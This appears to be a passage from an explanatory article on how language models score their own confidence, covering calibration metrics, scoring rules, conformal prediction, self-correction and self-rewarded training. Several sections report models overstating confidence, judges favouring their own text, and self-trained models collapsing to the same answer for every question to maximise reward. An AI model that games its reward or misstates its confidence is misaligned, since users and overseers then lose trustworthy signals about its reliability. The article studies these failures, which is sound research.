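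The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 1 when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and it averages 0.5 when scores are assigned at random. It is also 0.5 when every answer gets the same score, such as 0.7, because every pair is a tie.

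The system with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 does a little better. Its 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 40 × 20 = 800 pairs, and 1,000 pairs are ties. The AUROC is (800 + 500)/2,100, or about 0.62.

Real models can show almost no discrimination. In an experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their confidence from 1 to 6, and the average rating was only 0.001 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Ratings were 0.06 points higher on right answers without feedback and 0.06 points lower with feedback, so the two small effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

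A system that gives every right answer a confidence of 0.2 and every wrong answer 0.1 separates them perfectly, so its AUROC is 1, but its calibration is very poor. Anyone with some labelled answers can fix this by converting 0.2 to 1 and 0.1 to 0. A system that gives every answer the same score is harder to fix, because no conversion can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that methods that improve only calibration or only separation can make the other worse, so developers need to measure both.

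### Four ways to get a score from a language model

*Token probabilities.* To generate text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If a prompt asks for one of the letters A to D, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the model's confidence. Some of the probability may go to other tokens, so Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the chosen letter's probability by the total for the valid options. If A has a probability of 0.3 and the four letters together have 0.5, the confidence in A is 0.6.

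This works less well for free text, because the probability is split among different forms of the same answer, such as "12" and "a dozen". It also fails when the model reasons in writing first. Once the text contains "so the answer must be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was.

A user can prompt a model to state an answer and the probability that the answer is right. This works even when the company that runs the model doesn't reveal token probabilities.

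*Agreement among samples.* The user asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the generation. If seven of the answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. This takes ten times as much computation as a single answer, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it all ten times.

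One way to measure a model's confidence in its answer is to show it the answer in a second prompt and ask whether the answer is correct. The confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has a probability of 0.2, the confidence is 0.75.

### Early evidence from 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) made the last method well known. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

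The models had more difficulty judging their own answers than judging options that people had written. One likely reason is that a model's mistakes are usually answers to which it gave a fairly high probability. Without examples in the prompt, most scores were near 0.5 and calibration was poor. Adding twenty examples improved calibration much more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short.

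Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question in the training set, they generated 30 answers and counted how many were right. The ability to predict success on trivia carried over only partly to another kind of question. The largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. The score on story completion rose to 0.85 when they added that task and two others to the training.

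### The hard-easy effect

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test of 11 models from 2024 to mid-2025, which are older than today's best. The researchers preregistered the test, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting the data. The models stated 88 per cent confidence on average and were right 79 per cent of the time.

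The size and direction of the error depended on difficulty. To study this, Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval, in which the model is given an American's sex and current age and guesses that person's age at death. It also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability, so the testers know exactly how hard each question is.

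| Guess must be within | Average stated confidence | Real probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Psychologists call this pattern the *hard-easy effect* and have found it in people too. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. For example, a system that always states 80 per cent confidence is overconfident by 20 points on a test where it gets 60 per cent right, and underconfident by 15 points where it gets 95 per cent right. A user therefore can't rely on a model's calibration on one test to predict its calibration on a harder one.

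Five of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. The comparison is not entirely fair because many answers from three of the reasoning models showed signs that the life tables had been in their training data. The hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues excluded all answers with such signs.

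Not all reasoning models gave sensible scores, however. In another test, models rated their confidence in answers that the prompt presented as their own, 52 per cent of which were right. OpenAI's o3 gave an average confidence of 54 per cent, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, also a reasoning model, gave 96 per cent.

Models also tend to state their confidence in round numbers. On LifeEval, 91 per cent of the confidence values stated by the non-reasoning models were multiples of five per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the reasoning models and fewer than one per cent of token probabilities. In the three models that allowed a comparison, stated confidence was still usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

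A model's confidence can distinguish right answers from wrong ones well on average and still miss some good reasons for doubt. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model's confidence distinguished right from wrong medical answers with an AUROC of about 0.87. It was lower when information was missing, but it did not fall significantly when pieces of information conflicted.

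### How training changes confidence

A model's training method affects its token probabilities. Suppose the right answer to a certain kind of question is A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and nothing in the question indicates which is right. Let p be the probability the model gives to A.

In *supervised training*, the model receives the right answers, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave them. The average penalty is

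−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.6. The training therefore moves the model towards the true frequency.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates answers and gets a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest at p = 1. This training moves the model towards always answering A, with a token probability close to 1, even though A is right only 60 per cent of the time.

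Xie and colleagues tested the effect on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained copies of it on the same data from seven benchmarks using three methods: supervised training, GRPO and DPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, and DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
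| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

They sorted each model's answers to trivia questions by confidence into ten equal groups. In the fifth group, the original model's average confidence was 1.000, but only 45 per cent of the answers were right. After supervised training, the average confidence in the fifth group was 0.46, and 44 per cent were right.

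Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but their figures support this only for DPO's AUROC. GRPO left the AUROC almost unchanged, and both methods lowered the ECE. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and excessive confidence. The original model had also already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how well calibrated it was before that training. The experiment is good evidence that supervised training can repair confidence, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused the damage.

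*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports similar results. GRPO raised accuracy more than supervised training did, but left most confidence values close to 1. Supervised training improved calibration, even on data unlike the training data.

To correct the calibration of a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, Kadavath and colleagues divided the logarithms of its token probabilities by a constant, called the *temperature*, and converted the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. With a temperature of 2.5, a probability of 0.99 for one of two options becomes 0.86. This adjustment alone largely fixed calibration on three tests. It works when training has exaggerated the probabilities but left them in a useful order. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that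 a temperature adjustment cannot undo.

Supervised training doesn't always help either. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that it made some confidence scores worse, and that the best score to use could change from one pass through the training data to the next. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), training widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers in some conditions but did not detectably improve a standard measure of discrimination. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

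Better calibration makes a self-score more useful. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25 to only 31 per cent, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. With the supervised model, the share rose from 2 to 84 per cent. At a threshold of 0.7, the supervised model looked up documents for 58 per cent of questions and achieved 95 per cent of the accuracy gain it would have had from looking them up for every question.

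### A penalty that rewards honest scores

Developers can also train the stated confidence directly by using a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average when the confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. The most common one is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the confidence q and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is therefore (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong.

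Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p − 2pq + q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, and the second doesn't depend on q, so the expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, stating 0.5 gives 0.25, and stating 1 gives 0.30.

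Some penalties that look sensible encourage a system to overstate its confidence. One example is the plain difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 − q for a right answer and q for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is p + q(1 − 2p). For any p above 0.5, this is lowest at q = 1, so a system would do best to state complete certainty in an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right.

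The Brier score also rewards discrimination. The system that always states 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21. The system that states 0.9 or 0.6 is right just as often and is worse calibrated, but its average penalty is lower, at 0.205, because its scores carry some information about which answers are right.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model reasons, answers and then states a confidence q. Its reward is 1 or 0 for the answer, minus the Brier penalty. The first part is necessary because a system trained on the penalty alone could avoid it completely by giving answers that are certainly wrong, with a confidence of 0. With both parts and an honest q, the expected reward is

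p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

This depends on the choice of scoring rule. The logarithmic penalty, −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper. But an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.5, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, would have a reward of 0. The model could do better by giving the wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that suitable bounded penalties, such as the Brier score, avoid this problem.

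They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared it with a copy rewarded only for right answers. The table also gives averages for six other sets of questions that neither model had trained on.

| Reward | Questions | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
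|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Like the training data | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| With Brier penalty | Like the training data | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Right answers only | Other sets | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| With Brier penalty | Other sets | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward had the same figures as a system that gives every answer a confidence of 1.0, so it was in effect the always-yes checker. A system that did this and got 63 per cent of its answers right would have an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5.

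The Brier penalty almost eliminated the miscalibration on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before it stated a confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar questions the model with the Brier penalty was still poorly calibrated, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

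The starting point for this kind of training also matters. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the best results came from a preliminary stage of supervised training that taught reasoning from right answers only and confidence from both right and wrong answers. A model that sees confidence values only for right answers gets little practice at giving low ones.

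None of these methods lets a system find out by itself how often it is right. Nobody knows p for a single answer, so training uses the outcome, which is labelled from outside the system. If the system supplied its own labels, it would learn to predict which answers it would approve. Damani and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer, as did Xie and colleagues. Any fault in the labels passes into the scores. For the paragraph questions, Damani and colleagues accepted only an exact match with the reference text, so the model learned to estimate the probability of a match. That probability is lower than the probability of being right if some right answers use different words.

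### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* also uses outside labels, but it uses them to produce a set of possible answers that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, *split conformal prediction*, which works with any model and doesn't change the model's training.

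Suppose a user wants an error level of 10 per cent and has 99 labelled cases that the model has never seen. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each case, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n cases and an error level α, this is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
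3. For a new question, include every answer whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. For a question whose four options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. If one option has a probability of 0.95, the set contains only that one. A larger set means the model is more uncertain.

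The method guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This follows from ranking the score of the new question's right answer among the 99 old scores. If the new case is like the old ones and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the right answer exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100.

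The argument requires the 100 cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent random draws from one population satisfy this. The model doesn't have to be good, and its probabilities don't have to be calibrated. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random noise, but the sets would then contain a random selection of about 90 per cent of all possible answers. Like the output of the system that always states 0.7, they would give the user no useful information.

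The number of labelled cases also matters. With only eight, the formula uses the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every possible answer. Even with 99, the 90 per cent is an average over the possible choices of labelled cases, and the long-run rate for one particular choice typically differs from it by about three points.

### Why there is no guarantee for a single answer

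The 90 per cent is also an average over questions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain this with the example of a doctor who predicts how patients will respond to a drug. If a tenth of the patients are under 25, the predictions could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and the 90 per cent guarantee would still hold, though it would not help a patient aged 22.

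When patients differ in continuous measurements, such as blood pressure, no method can guarantee 90 per cent for each patient, whatever the population is like, and still predict useful intervals. The labelled cases will almost certainly not include anyone exactly like the new patient. Without further assumptions, patients with exactly those measurements could respond completely differently from patients with very similar ones. An interval wide enough to allow for every possibility would be useless. Earlier researchers had proved that its expected width would be infinite for almost every such patient.

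A more modest aim for the doctor is an error rate of at most 5 per cent in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. A crude way to achieve this is to lower the overall error rate to 0.5 per cent. Even if all the errors fell on one such group, its error rate would be at most 0.005/0.1, or 5 per cent. But the resulting intervals are very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the population.

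The doctor can still do better by choosing a limited set of groups in advance, such as age bands, with enough labelled cases in each. The doctor can also assume that similar patients respond similarly, which is often reasonable, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. Researchers have also proposed weaker guarantees, as in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025).

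### When the data shift

All these scores are reliable only if new questions resemble the labelled ones. The ECE of the model with the Brier penalty rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. Conformal prediction can also fail. If, after the user sets the threshold, a fifth of the questions are of a new kind for which the right answer always falls outside the set, the sets will contain the right answer only 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the time, although the stated level is still 90 per cent.

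*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a limit on the loss. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the probability that the set contains the right answer is at least

1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ).

Here Z is the list of labelled cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ is the same list with case i and the new case swapped. The distance d is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two lists. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change these probabilities, so every distance is zero and the original guarantee holds. The user chooses the weights behind w̃ᵢ in advance, and can give recent cases more weight if conditions change gradually. But the distances depend on how the new data arise, which the user usually doesn't know, so the formula is more useful for explaining the loss than for predicting it.

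The guarantee can fail if an operator changes a model's settings after calibration, even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested 8 language models with 12 configurations, varying the temperature and the *quantisation*, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They found that a test with unchanged settings can substantially overstate how often the sets will contain the right answer when the model is used with different settings.

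Suppose the right answer to a two-option question has a probability of 0.20, which is above the 0.15 threshold for inclusion in the set. If the operator lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the probability falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.06, and the right answer drops out of the set.

Other models' answers can also cause a shift. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer fell from 90 to 74 per cent when the model saw other models unanimously give a wrong answer. To restore the guarantee after such a shift, the operator needs new labelled cases from the conditions in which people will use the model.

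## Learning systems that grade and train on their own answers

In the examples so far, a user reads the self-score and decides what to do with it. Developers can also feed the score back into the system, which can then revise a low-scoring answer or generate several answers and output the one with the highest score. If developers use the score as the reward in training, it changes the model itself. A mistaken score can then affect later answers and, if the model keeps grading its own work, later scores too.

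### Why judging can be easier than producing

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, as with CompCert's register allocation. If checking is also easier for a language model, its verdicts on its own answers carry information that it didn't use to produce those answers. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the *generation–verification gap*.

A simple measure of the gap is the accuracy of the answers a model approves minus the accuracy of all its answers. Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time, and it approves 80 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it approves 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64 per cent of the approved answers are right and the gap is 24 percentage points. If the model approved half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, the gap would be zero.

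Xie and colleagues asked five models whether their own answers to trivia questions were correct. The models' verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, but their confidence levels were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.18 to 0.41. These AUROCs may overstate how well a model can choose among several answers to one question. A model that only detects hard questions gets a high AUROC, because most of its wrong answers are to those questions, but it may give every answer to the same question the same score.

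*Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?* tested eleven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model chose between two of its own solutions and reported its confidence. The models that were better at telling the solutions apart tended to be worse calibrated. A group of larger models judged which solutions were right, so any errors they shared with the smaller models would have distorted the result.

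### A theorem about the two kinds of error

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model's error rate in producing text is at least about twice its error rate in judging whether text is correct. The theorem applies to a *base model*, which is trained only to predict text, and assumes that the training text contained no errors.

The judge in the theorem is the model's own probability of generating a statement. It accepts a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Half of the judge's test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half consists of errors drawn at random. Then

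generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ, which measures miscalibration, is the difference between the share of the training text that the judge accepts and the share of the model's own output that it accepts.

The factor of two comes from adding up the judge's two kinds of mistake:

- The judge accepts an error. The model generates each such error with a probability above 1/|E|, but the test presents it with a probability of only half of 1/|E|. The model therefore generates these errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.
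- The judge rejects a valid statement. If it rejects a share r of the valid text, this adds r/2 to the judging error, because valid text is half of the test. By the definition of δ, the judge also rejects at least r − δ of the model's output. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that, since there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors.

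A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the judging error is 20 per cent, the generation error is at least about 39 per cent minus δ. Kalai and colleagues show that δ should be small for base models, but later training can make it large.

For multiple-choice questions with C options, the factor is 2(1 − 1/C), and the judging error is the lowest this kind of judge can achieve. With two options the factor is 1, so the theorem no longer implies that judging is easier.

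The theorem gives only limited support to self-grading, because its judge is tested on errors drawn at random, most of which are probably easy to reject. A model that grades its own answers has to judge the errors it generates, and the theorem's judge accepts every error whose probability under the model is above 1/|E|. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a model can recognise its own mistakes.

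### Revising an answer

A model can lower its score by reviewing its own answers. Suppose it gets 95 of 100 questions right, then on review changes 10 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 30 per cent of its wrong ones. It loses 9.5 right answers and gains 1.5, so its score falls to 87. A model with the same rates that started with 50 right answers would lose 5 and gain 15, raising its score to 60.

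In 2023 Aman Madaan and colleagues reported that models improved their output on a range of tasks by criticising and rewriting it, a method called Self-Refine. The gains were large for tasks such as writing dialogue but very small for mathematics. Later that year Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 per cent after one round of self-correction and to 89.0 per cent after two.

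Huang and colleagues also explained that some earlier experiments had found gains because the experimenters used the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never changed a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent on the same kind of problem with this help, but its score fell slightly without it.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since trained models to correct themselves. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind described SCoRe, a method that rewards a model for its second attempt at a problem as well as its first. Before the training, a second attempt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a mathematics test from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent. Afterwards, it raised accuracy from 60.0 to 64.4 per cent. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, recheck their work while writing out their reasoning.

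SCoRe and DeepSeek-R1 both used rewards based on known right answers or automatic tests to train models that can correct an answer without feedback. The results are evidence that a model can learn good self-criticism from an outside check, but not that it can learn this through self-criticism alone.

### Judges that prefer their own writing

Essays and summaries have no answer key, so developers often ask a language model to grade them. A model that grades its own answer against others may favour its own. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 per cent higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 about 25 per cent higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers thought their data too limited to establish whether models favour their own answers.

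In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found a link between a model's ability to recognise its own text and its preference for that text. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries better, the models also preferred them more. Koki Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation that year. They found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores than people do to text it can easily predict, whoever wrote it, and a model can usually predict its own text easily. If so, hiding the author's name doesn't help, and text from a similar model gets some of the same advantage.

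A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, published in 2025, separated justified preference from bias by using tasks with checkable answers. Much of the stronger models' preference was justified. But when a strong model's answer was wrong, the model was especially likely to prefer it anyway. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this bias.

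When a model chooses only among its own answers, adding the same bonus to all their scores does not change the choice. The bonus matters when the judge compares answers from different models, or when an answer must reach a fixed score to pass. A preference for predictable text is worse because it can also distort the choice among a model's own answers, favouring a common mistake over an unusual solution.

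### Correcting confidence without labels

The most successful use of the gap in training so far may be to correct what a model states about its confidence. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, describe a method called SECL, which works while the model is in use:

1. The model answers a question and states its confidence.
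2. A frozen copy of the original model estimates how likely the answer is to be true, and does the same for several alternatives. The comparison is necessary because models tend to affirm whatever answer they see. A probability of 0.9 for the model's own answer means little if each alternative gets 0.8.
3. If the stated confidence differs clearly from the frozen copy's estimate, a small training step moves it towards that estimate. The target is half of the way there, but never more than 0.075 from the current value.

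Because the copy is frozen, training can't change the scores the model learns from. SECL also saves computation by training only in bursts, when the type of question seems to change. Hedna and colleagues tested it on 2,000 questions from four sets, covering mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. SECL trained on only 6 to 26 per cent of the questions.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
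|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 |

The ECE fell by 56 to 78 per cent, and accuracy hardly changed. But the AUROC fell on three of the four models, making those three slightly less useful to someone deciding which answers to check. When Hedna and colleagues presented the four sets in reverse order, the ECE fell by only 16 to 60 per cent.

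SECL can only pass on the information in the frozen copy's estimates. On a fifth model, Qwen 2.5-3B, those estimates were no better than the model's stated confidence, so they gave SECL no better signal to train on. Hedna and colleagues also tried training Llama 3.2-3B on the agreement among ten sampled answers. The ECE rose to 0.432, about 2.5 times its value before any training, because the model often repeated the same mistake and learned to be confident in it.

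SECL uses no labels while it runs, but its developers needed them beforehand to choose models and settings. They chose four models on which the frozen copy's estimates were better calibrated than stated confidence, and they chose settings by comparing the resulting ECE. Both comparisons require knowing which answers are right. A user who applied SECL to a new model without labels could not tell whether it was making calibration better or worse.

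### When the majority is wrong

Developers can also train a model to give better answers without labelled data, by sampling many answers to each question and treating the most common one as correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40 per cent of the time, and no single wrong answer more than 10 per cent of the time. Among 64 samples, the right answer will almost always be the most common. The method can work because the most common answer is then far more reliable than a single sample.

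Now suppose that 40 per cent of the samples are still right, but 45 per cent share one wrong answer, perhaps because the question is easy to misread. The remaining 15 per cent are scattered among other answers. In a large enough sample, the shared wrong answer is the most common, so each sample that gives it gets a reward of 1 and each right sample gets 0.

The table shows what happens if every round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer and the wrong answer wins each vote. The last column shows the right answer's share if the reward comes from an answer key instead.

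| Rounds of training | Shared wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer, with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 62% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 77% | 17% | 73% |
| 3 | 87% | 10% | 84% |
| 4 | 93% | 5% | 91% |

The average reward equals the winning answer's share, so with voting the reward rises from 0.45 to 0.93 while the model gets worse. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

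With a limited number of samples, the outcome depends partly on luck. If the model samples 64 answers for each vote, the right answer wins about three votes out of ten at the start. A few lucky wins can tip the model towards the right answer, but each time the wrong answer wins, it becomes more likely to win again.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved a general version of this. If training keeps selecting the same answer and raising its probability, that probability approaches 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result. He, Zuo and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using the model's own certainty as the reward. In 22 cases, training only raised the model's confidence in its initial answer. In the other three, two wrong answers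 became right and one right answer became wrong.

### Early gains and later collapse

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, made training on majority votes popular. The model samples 64 answers to each test question, takes the most common one as the label, and trains on 32 of the samples, without ever seeing the answer key. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. After training, even the model's single answers were more accurate than its most common answers had been before.

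The method needs a model that is already fairly good at the task, because a model that is almost never right will rarely produce a correct majority. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B gained 21 and 28 points on two tests, but only 0.3 points on a third, where it had started at 1.5 per cent.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the same way on larger sets of problems and compared the results with training on correct answers. The two methods reached about the same peak score on two of the three sets. On the hardest set, DAPO, their scores rose together at first, but the self-trained model peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse. At the same time, its reward jumped, and its output became a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to every question.

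A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can earn the highest possible reward by giving the same answer to everything. Such a model resembles the checker that always prints "correct", except that it learned the behavior in training and nobody wrote it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a later stage of this process. On one question about preparing a sugar solution and another about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model worked out the right results, 68.4 grams and a formula, but gave 0 as its final answer to both and earned full reward each time.

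Rewarding certainty instead of agreement leads to a similar decline. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three rewards of this kind. Base models usually improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below their starting performance, although a model specialised in mathematics kept improving. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, such as using the required answer format, and little from better reasoning. As training continued, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders a step. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little.

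He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards and found that they fail in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and a measure called self-certainty. Even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

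Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Stop training at the peak. A small set of labelled problems, one per cent of the training data, was enough to find it.
- Take the votes from the original model and keep them fixed. This prevented the collapse and worked about as well as updating the votes during training.
- Train only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse considerably. The share of samples that agree with the majority can identify these problems without labels.

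Small sets of questions are also safer. On a set of 30 competition problems, the model soon settled on an answer to each and had nothing more to learn from the votes, so its accuracy stayed high. But the model can still get worse on individual questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training recovered the initial majority's correct solutions on some problems and lost them on others, where it had repeatedly rewarded a wrong majority. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a safeguard against such losses, which raised one model's average score from 57.6 to 59.7 per cent.

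### Why many wrong votes do little harm

Training on wrong votes can work, which is surprising if they are so damaging. The example with 40 and 45 per cent considers one question in isolation, but a model usually trains on hundreds of questions at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a question's own label accounted for less than one per cent of the change in the model's answer to it. Nearly all the rest came from the other questions in the batch.

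The harm from wrong labels therefore depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct rewards and compared the resulting training step with the one fully correct rewards would produce. They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two steps, which is 1 if the steps point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they point in opposing directions.

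| Source of the reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement with the correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Errors placed at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Errors that favour long answers when right and short ones when wrong | 20% | 0.29 |
| The same rule, with more errors | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

The figures are estimates corrected for sampling noise, so one of them can be slightly above 1. Random errors cancel out, but the same number of errors with a common cause changes the direction of training. The errors in majority votes behaved like random ones. Whether errors are random or have a common cause also matters for a second checker.

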